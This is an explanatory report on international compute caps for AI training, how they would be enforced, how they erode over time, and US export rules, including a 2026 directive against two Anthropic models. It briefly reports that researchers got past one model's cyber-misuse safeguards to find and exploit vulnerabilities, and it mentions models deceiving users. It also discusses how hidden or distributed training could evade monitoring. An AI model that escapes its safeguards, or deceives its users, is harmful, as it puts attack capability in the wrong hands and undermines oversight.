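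The licensing procedure also varies. If a French company wants to train a model with 10^23 FLOP under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, France must first give an international technical body access to the training code and data, and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must then approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse. The inspectors check that the company uses only training methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities. The body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above the cap, unless the United States or China objects.

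Aguirre's example begins with the United States. The White House would ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP if they are based in the country, do business there or use chips made there. Companies operating in the United States would register runs above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency.

### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit training that was already common when Scher and colleagues proposed it. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they expect models to be safe with the methods of 2025, and left a margin for more efficient methods. They argue that setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low, since nobody knows where the danger begins.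 They point out that arms treaties have also set limits below what countries already had, as when the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap dozens of large warships.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow fifty times the training compute of GPT-4 and stop only the largest projects. Aguirre partly offsets this higher cap by counting more compute toward it. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the small model's total includes the compute used to train the large one. A developer that used 9 × 10^26 FLOP on a large model and 2 × 10^26 on a small one trained on its output would exceed the cap, although neither run would alone.

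Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of old models, because many companies have already published their models' parameters and no treaty could recall those parameters. The limit is meant to keep people from substantially improving the published models.

The two caps also affect very different groups. At Heim's price per chip-hour, a run of 10^27 FLOP costs about $1.25 billion, which very few companies can afford. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million, which many start-ups and some universities can afford. A run at the monitoring level of 10^22 FLOP costs only $12,500, so American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve many academic projects. The choice between the caps depends on how near the danger is and how much ordinary research one would give up for a wider safety margin.

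### Three enforcement tasks

These proposals concentrate on training because controlling a finished model is much harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on only a few. The parameters of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy.

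Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored data centres from breaking the rule, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips.

**Monitored data centres.** Inspectors would have continuous access to the building, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure electricity use and network traffic. They could rerun parts of a declared job to check that the developer had described it truthfully. If doubts remained, they could have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, even under a low cap, because inspectors would monitor every chip individually. Barnett is more worried that governments won't trust the instruments. Rivals might then insist on switching everything off, which would also stop everyone from using existing models.

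Chips could do some of the monitoring. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a licence that lets a chip perform a fixed number of operations, after which it stops or slows down until its owner gets a new licence. Manufacturers could add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a skilled attacker might get around it. A sealed module with its own processor would be more secure but would take several years to develop. Developers could still try to split a large run into many small ones, so each module could issue a receipt for the operations used to produce each intermediate result. An inspector could then add up all the compute used to produce a finished model.

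Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. This is feasible because only a few suppliers matter besides TSMC. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of sites. A secret factory is unlikely for now, because a plant that can make frontier chips is enormous and extremely complex.

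**Hidden chips.** Researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

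Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located data centres holding about 15% of the chips, or three million, though it looked only for large sites and a government could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because these sites need large cooling towers that are unusual on buildings of that size. In one test, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

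The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each cap at 40% utilisation.

| H100s at the site | Can satellites find it? | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless the owner disguises it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and it is hard to disguise | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

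A lower cap on training compute leaves a wider safety margin but is harder to enforce, because smaller sites can break it. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors mainly need to worry about sites so large that they are hard to hide, but with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, someone could break the rule within a year using the chips in a single container. The search for hidden chips is therefore the first of the three tasks to fail as the cap is lowered.

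Scher and colleagues propose requiring countries to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into registered sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But registration wouldn't reveal owners who disobey, so intelligence agencies would still need informants, sales records and electricity data to find them.

The detection limit of 10,000 H100s comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the study did not test sites that somebody had tried to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

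### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September 2026. The bill is activity-based because it would apply to any person or company, whatever their nationality, but it defines what it bans by what an AI system can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, systems that somebody could easily modify to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It gives no compute figure.

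The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Britain has a bill with the same aim.

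A ban on capabilities covers cases that a cap would miss. If someone found a way to build a dangerous system with 10^23 FLOP, the bill would prohibit it, but every cap in the first table would allow it. Officials would also have to keep lowering a cap as training methods improved, while the bill's definition would not need to change.

This trigger, like any based on capability, has the disadvantage that the test comes after training. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they chose FLOP for this reason. A developer might not learn that it had committed a serious crime until the finished model was tested. The new department would then supervise the model's destruction, although, as Barnett argues, it may be impossible to show that no copies remain.

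The pause would avoid this problem by stopping development earlier, but officials would need to decide which development counts as "advanced", a word the summary does not define. They could use a compute threshold. According to Congress Docket, another Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition proposed by the Energy Secretary.

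The Sanders and Casar bill would ban more than superintelligence. Del Schlangen, writing in Reason in November 2026, quotes a provision that would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six listed characteristics is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and others include deceiving humans and helping to design biological weapons. Schlangen points out that, according to the sponsors' own press release, today's models are automating research to build smarter AI, so by their account the bill would outlaw models already in use.

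This is a serious drafting problem if the sponsors want to ban only future systems. Current models already deceive their users at times, so a literal reading might cover nearly all of them. A FLOP limit could also be too strict, but a company would at least know whether a planned model would exceed it.

An earlier bill, described in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), would ban the construction of new AI data centres rather than limit training. The ban would slow the growth of compute, but on its own it would let companies train models of any size in the data centres they already have.

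### The main objections

**State intrusion.** Governments would have to register privately owned chips, monitor what people compute and regularly interview AI researchers to check that they weren't working on forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues think thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to work on those methods. They acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and international control of the monitoring as safeguards. They also say that most owners could keep their data centres, and that few individuals own more than 16 H100s.

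Their main reply is that the alternative is worse for freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly would probably find the inspections excessive, because the alternative they expect is much more ordinary.

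**Lost benefits.** A cap would prevent the training of models that might have cured diseases or made people richer. Under the treaty, people could keep using existing models, and developers of specialised systems could apply for exemptions. But developers could not get an exemption for a more capable general-purpose model merely because it would be useful, and the halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this cost because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Their argument is weaker for a reader who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand or that a halt would hardly reduce it.

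Governments could keep more of the benefits by imposing the cap only once models looked dangerous. The argument against waiting is that nobody has a reliable warning sign and that waiting too long would be hard to undo. Once a developer had trained a model that was dangerous to run, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want the two countries to offer other states security and access to AI for permitted uses if they join, and to pressure any state that refuses by denying it chips, imposing sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting its AI projects.

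That could work against a small country that depends on imported chips, but disrupting a nuclear-armed state's project could start a war. The plan also depends on an agreement between the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call.

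This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill because it would pause American development before any international agreement existed. Casar answered critics in the industry that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a fair argument for binding rules, but it leaves open what would happen if Chinese companies carried on. Under the bill, however, the government would have to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

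Some critics think the treaty is too lenient because a country that left would still have its chips. A state with 100,000 H100s in registered data centres could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, in about a month. Other governments would notice immediately but would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They rejected that option because it would also deprive people of the AI systems they already use.

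## Why does each kind of control weaken over time?

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed limit on training compute allows a more capable model each year. Researchers call these efficiency gains algorithmic progress, although some come from better training data. Export controls weaken if a rival copies the leader's models or makes its own chips.

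### How fast the need for compute falls

The best-known estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the initial training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell almost threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this figure, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

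Estimates based on newer models mostly show compute requirements falling faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. That requirement fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the levels are averaged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

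Estimates of how quickly AI training becomes more efficient vary widely because companies rarely publish their training compute and because models soon score near the maximum on the tests used to compare them. Many trend lines are based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI reports that direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give anything from a twofold to a 400-fold improvement a year. In one extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to about 240-million-fold in a year.

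Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves every D months. After t months it takes

10^26 × 2^(−t/D) FLOP

The table applies this formula to a slow estimate, Epoch AI's best guess and MIRI's fastest figure.

| Halving time (D) | Compute needed after 1 year (FLOP) | After 3 years (FLOP) | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | 3.7 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
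| 3.6 months | 10^25 | 10^23 | 2 years |
| 2 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 13 months |

The last column uses the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. By the time a capability that now takes 10,000 H100s 290 days to train fits under that cap, 100 H100s could train it in the same time, and those fit in a shipping container. The fastest rate probably can't last, since after three years it would let a single H100 train the capability in 11 days. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the cap would stop excluding this capability within five years.

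### Progress that depends on large training runs

All these rates come from a period when developers were also training larger and larger models, so progress might be slower under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To perform equally well, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore come from an old idea that saves more compute in larger runs.

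Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates that the improvements in that study add up to a 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 if training runs grow as they did, but only a 155-fold gain if a cap holds runs at 10^18 FLOP. Under the cap, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every 13 months instead of about every 7. At that rate, it would take seven years before 10^24 FLOP was enough to reach the capability in the table. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

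There are three reasons not to rely on the slower rate. The headline result of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that went no higher than 10^18. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. And *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were making large runs. Under a lasting limit, they would have strong reason to look for methods suited to small ones. A cap would probably erode more slowly than the table implies, but a government that counted on seven years would be taking a big risk.

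### Capability that doesn't come from one big training run

A training threshold works best when most of a model's ability comes from one large training run that its developer can measure. Four changes in how developers build and use AI have made this less true.

**Compute spent on answers.** A model can do better if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and picks the best. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers at once might take only 10^24 when it uses more compute on each answer. Extra reasoning eventually brings diminishing returns, but it is also getting cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that, for openly published models, better software alone cuts the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of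 about 3.2 a year.

A training threshold can't sensibly count inference compute, because inference happens after training has ended and the total depends mostly on how popular the model is. Governments would need a separate rule for it, such as a limit on a cluster's computing speed. The American data-centre clause already restricts inference for the customers it covers.

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it used a smaller model and concentrated on this later stage.

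A threshold can include this compute, as the one in California's SB 53 does. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out the compute for failed experiments and for the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

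In **distillation**, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. The European guidelines don't count the stronger model's training compute toward the small model's total. Aguirre's proposed cap would count it, so legislators could change the European rule to do the same.

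The count would be hard to check, though. A developer that buys answers from another company's model usually doesn't know how much compute went into that model. The other company may not know that its answers are helping to train a competitor, and American officials accuse Chinese firms of training models this way. AI-written text is also common on the internet. The Commission excludes publicly available artificial data partly because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data.

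Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but helps much less in reaching new ones. If everyone obeyed a cap, developers could still distill from models trained before it, but no stronger models would appear for them to distill from. Some of the fast progress of recent years would then run out.

Developers can divide a training run between data centres that exchange data only occasionally. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning suits this arrangement because the machines need to share fewer model updates. A legal FLOP threshold already covers such a run, since operations can be added up across sites, but each site may be too small for inspectors to notice. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such training produces, though a skilled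 developer might disguise that traffic.

### Why a cap erodes faster than a lead

Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of such progress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

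The access effect defeats a cap, while the performance effect helps preserve a lead. Suppose again that the leading country trains its best model with 10^27 FLOP and its rival uses 10^26. If new methods make everyone's training ten times as efficient, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but a cap of 10^26 FLOP now allows a model that used to take 10^27.

Shared progress can even widen a lead. In the comparison between the Transformer and the LSTM, the new design gave the smaller developer about a sixfold gain and a developer with 30 times as much compute a 26-fold gain. Leading companies can also keep their best methods secret.

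Denial weakens when the rival makes gains that the leader doesn't share. The rival can distil or steal the leader's models, download models with published parameters, or make its own chips. An American export control can't stop a Chinese company from using a chip designed and made in China without American technology. A compute cap that China had accepted would cover that chip too, although inspectors would still have to find it.

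### Where the lead stops mattering

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a lead lasts depends on how one measures it. The paper uses effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods and hardware. If a measure of performance has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially, even if the leader's grows faster. On many measures without a maximum, the gap lasts or widens.

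The same two models can show both patterns. Suppose the leader's model makes a mistake in 0.1% of the steps of a task and the rival's in 1%, and that one mistake ruins the task. If mistakes are independent, the longest task that a model has an even chance of finishing is

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate

The leader's model can manage about 690 steps and the rival's about 69. On a five-step task, they succeed 99.5% and 95.1% of the time. If both cut their errors tenfold, the leader's model can manage 6,900 steps and the rival's 690, so the tenfold lead remains. But their success rates on the five-step task rise to 99.95% and 99.5%, and few users would notice the difference.

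Limits on compute can eventually stop mattering for a particular task. In chess, the best programs keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so a country that only wanted to beat human players would gain nothing from a better computer.

The claim that shared progress leaves denial intact therefore fails when a fixed level of capability is enough to do harm. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a model that guides a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a model can do that reliably, it matters little that somebody else has a better one. Denial then only buys time. If the rival's compute is smaller than the amount needed today by a factor of r, and its hardware doesn't improve, it must wait

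delay = D × log2(r)

A rival with a tenth of the necessary compute would wait 28 months at the slow rate in the table, a year at Epoch AI's best guess, and less than seven months at the fastest rate. Any new chips it obtained would shorten the wait.

A lead in AI still has value where attackers and defenders both use it. A country with better models might find and repair weaknesses in its software before a rival's models could exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even much better models would not protect the defender. So as AI progress reaches both sides, denying a rival compute remains largely effective in military or economic competition, but becomes less effective at keeping the rival from getting a model that can design pathogens.

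### Moving the threshold

The obvious way to keep a cap effective is to lower it as methods improve. Legislators have already provided for changes to the thresholds that trigger legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology requires it. In California, the Department of Technology must assess each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

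But these thresholds may well go up. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European one to 10^26 FLOP, because the compute used for the largest models has been doubling about every six months. Raising a threshold makes sense if it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, just as American officials kept raising the computer limits of the 1990s when ordinary machines reached them. But a cap meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to go down.

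Officials would struggle to decide how far to lower the cap. To keep excluding the capability in the table, a cap just below 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^25 within a year at the slow rate and to 1.6 × 10^24 at the fast one. A cap set for the slow rate would allow the dangerous model if the fast rate turned out to be right, and the opposite mistake would ban a lot of harmless research.

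Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement also gets more expensive as the cap falls, because more people can break the rule. Barnett thinks that if a single consumer graphics card could eventually train a dangerous model, governments could probably no longer control AI through compute at all.

### Limiting research

Governments could instead try to slow the progress itself. Barnett argues that a halt lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, ideally only on work that improves general AI capabilities or makes it easier to spread training across sites. Researchers could evade the rules by moving to a country that ignores them, and governments might refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. The restrictions would also prevent some useful discoveries, since a method that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train may do the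 same for a medical one.

Restrictions on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up the work. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

Forethought thinks research limits are less necessary under a cap than Scher and colleagues assumed, because the cap itself would slow progress if much of it depends on large runs. In that case, research limits would also be less effective without a cap, and a government that restricted research but let training runs grow would probably slow progress less than it hoped. In a large enough run, for example, even a badly built Transformer beats an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

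### Protecting a lead

To protect a lead, governments and companies would have to stop the leader's models and methods from spreading. They could guard model parameters against theft, watch for customers who seem to be distilling a model, and publish less. Outside researchers would then find it harder to study or build on the most advanced models.

Pilz and colleagues accept that dangerous capabilities will spread and want governments to use the time before that happens. Leading developers would test their models for such capabilities and warn the government, which could then prepare defences. How much this helps depends on how long the capabilities take to spread. Seven months might be enough to repair widely used software, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

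## How have the two designs been combined?

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control who could obtain AI chips and the largest models trained on them. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into three groups, set quotas for most of them, and required a licence to export certain models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The rule took effect on 13 January, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May.

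### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. The largest exception covered 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose firms it expected to use AI in ways that served American and allied security.

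A company located and headquartered in this group could buy any number of chips without a licence. It first had to certify that it would not pass them to companies from outside the group. It also had to promise not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, unless BIS agreed.

For Macau and the D:5 countries, the presumption of denial stayed in place.

All other countries fell in between. The favoured group excluded 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, a NATO ally. It also excluded India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

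### Quotas for the countries in between

BIS would normally approve licences for a country in the middle group until the chips installed there reached 790,000,000 TPP, a total for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

BIS could raise a country's quota by up to 100% if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

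A buyer could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP on that many H100s would take nearly five years at 40% utilisation. Thirty shell companies could together have ordered a country's whole quota without licences. Perhaps for that reason, BIS excluded sales through distributors from the licence exemption and required sellers to report every shipment above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s.

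Data-centre operators could get far more chips by applying for approved status and accepting security conditions. There were two classes of approved operator. A universal operator had its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners, and could build data centres almost anywhere with a single approval. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the partners, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. An American universal operator also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

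A national operator could come from any country except Macau and the countries in group D:5. It needed approval for its data centres in a particular country, and its limit rose every few months.

| Route to chips in a middle-group country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26,900,000 TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790,000,000 TPP per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 |
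| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 TPP per country, 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| National operator | 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal operator | 7% of the company's AI computing power in one country, 25% in all such countries | 70,000 and 250,000 for a company with a million H100s |

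The country quota was therefore much less restrictive than it looks. A single approved company in Malaysia could eventually have run six times as many chips as the quota allowed, and those chips would not have counted towards the quota. BIS wanted the quota to push companies to apply for approved status, which would have brought the big data centres under its security rules. The 7% limit also let a large American cloud company put more chips in Malaysia than all the ordinary licences for Malaysia combined would have allowed, so the rule probably favoured American companies over local ones that didn't get approval.

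The quotas also did not keep anyone below 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of that size in about two months. BIS expected the frontier to move well past that point by 2027, and it set the national operators' limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. BIS thus applied an unusually exact form of strategic denial to mostly friendly countries, by choosing the lag it wanted and converting it into a number of chips.

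### The licence for model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model and more easily strip out its safeguards. The rule required a licence to export a model's weights if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS would deny applications by default, except for the favoured group. Companies headquartered in that group could receive weights without a licence, even at their sites elsewhere, if they stored them securely and outside Macau and the D:5 countries.

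The requirement also covered foreign models, because BIS reasoned that nobody could train one of that size without chips that depended on American technology. A Brazilian company that trained such a model in Brazil would have needed an American licence to hand over its weights, even to another company in Brazil.

The exemptions were broad. Users could access any model over the internet. Developers could publish weights of any size, and could train a published model further using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used in its original training, whichever was greater. A closed model was also exempt if it was less capable than the best published one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen automatically as published models improved, limiting BIS's controls to capabilities that a rival could not already download.

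The rule never limited training inside the United States. An American company could train a model with 10^28 FLOP in Virginia, use it there and sell access to customers in São Paulo without a licence under the rule. It would have needed a licence to send the weights to São Paulo, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army.

BIS came closest to controlling training itself in its rules on rented compute, but these too singled out foreign customers. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS also warned cloud providers about customers from outside the favoured group who wanted to train a model above the threshold. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. Providers did not have to ask this of an American customer with the same training run.

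### The rule's reasons and its end

BIS defended the weights licence mainly as a way to prevent catastrophe. It expected models trained with 10^26 FLOP to make dangerous activities much easier, and gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights and so had the model's full abilities permanently. A single theft could be enough for this to happen, since the thief could copy the weights and send them anywhere. BIS also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

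These reasons apply whoever causes the harm, and a terrorist could steal weights from a building in Virginia as well as from one in Warsaw. Yet the rule imposed storage conditions only abroad. The 2023 executive order briefly required American developers to report at the same threshold, but President Trump revoked it a week after the export rule took effect. That left a control on foreigners. It might well have reduced theft and slowed the spread of dangerous models, and it also kept the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, which BIS openly described as a matter of American leadership. The danger was real, but it explains the security conditions much better than the quotas, since a cluster in Warsaw would have counted against Poland's allocation even if it trained a safe model.

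BIS defended its treatment of published weights on the grounds that it knew of no published model above 10^26 FLOP and judged that the benefits of publication still outweighed the risks. For example, small research groups use published models to study safety, and small companies build translation tools on them. BIS also promised to watch for new dangers. Its position was reasonable for early 2025, but the terrorist in BIS's own example could still wait for someone to publish a good enough model.

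On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would drop the rule. Morrison Foerster says this came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Poland probably objected to having a quota when neighboring Germany would have had none.

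The rule then remained law but went unenforced for a year and a half. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including the control on weights, in the same document that created the data-centre clause for Chinese customers. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception for companies that make or store chips.

### The directive against two Anthropic models

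In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further than the Diffusion Rule by restricting the use of a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

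On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreign citizens working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The reason given in the letter was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

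The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

The government had been alarmed by a report from Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the finding narrow and the flaws minor, and argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a clear and fair procedure.

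Anthropic later tested older and weaker models on the task. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot to lose. If it is right, the directive kept very little from Chinese or Russian intelligence, since one of the models that reproduced the exploit, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese.

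On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) quotes the second letter's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

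The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, which is a poor fit for restricting civilians such as a Canadian accountant. It also had to treat a model's answer as a "release" of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this stretches the term considerably, because a user never sees the weights or the source code. The best counterargument is that a rival could use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. The essay replies that export law does not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

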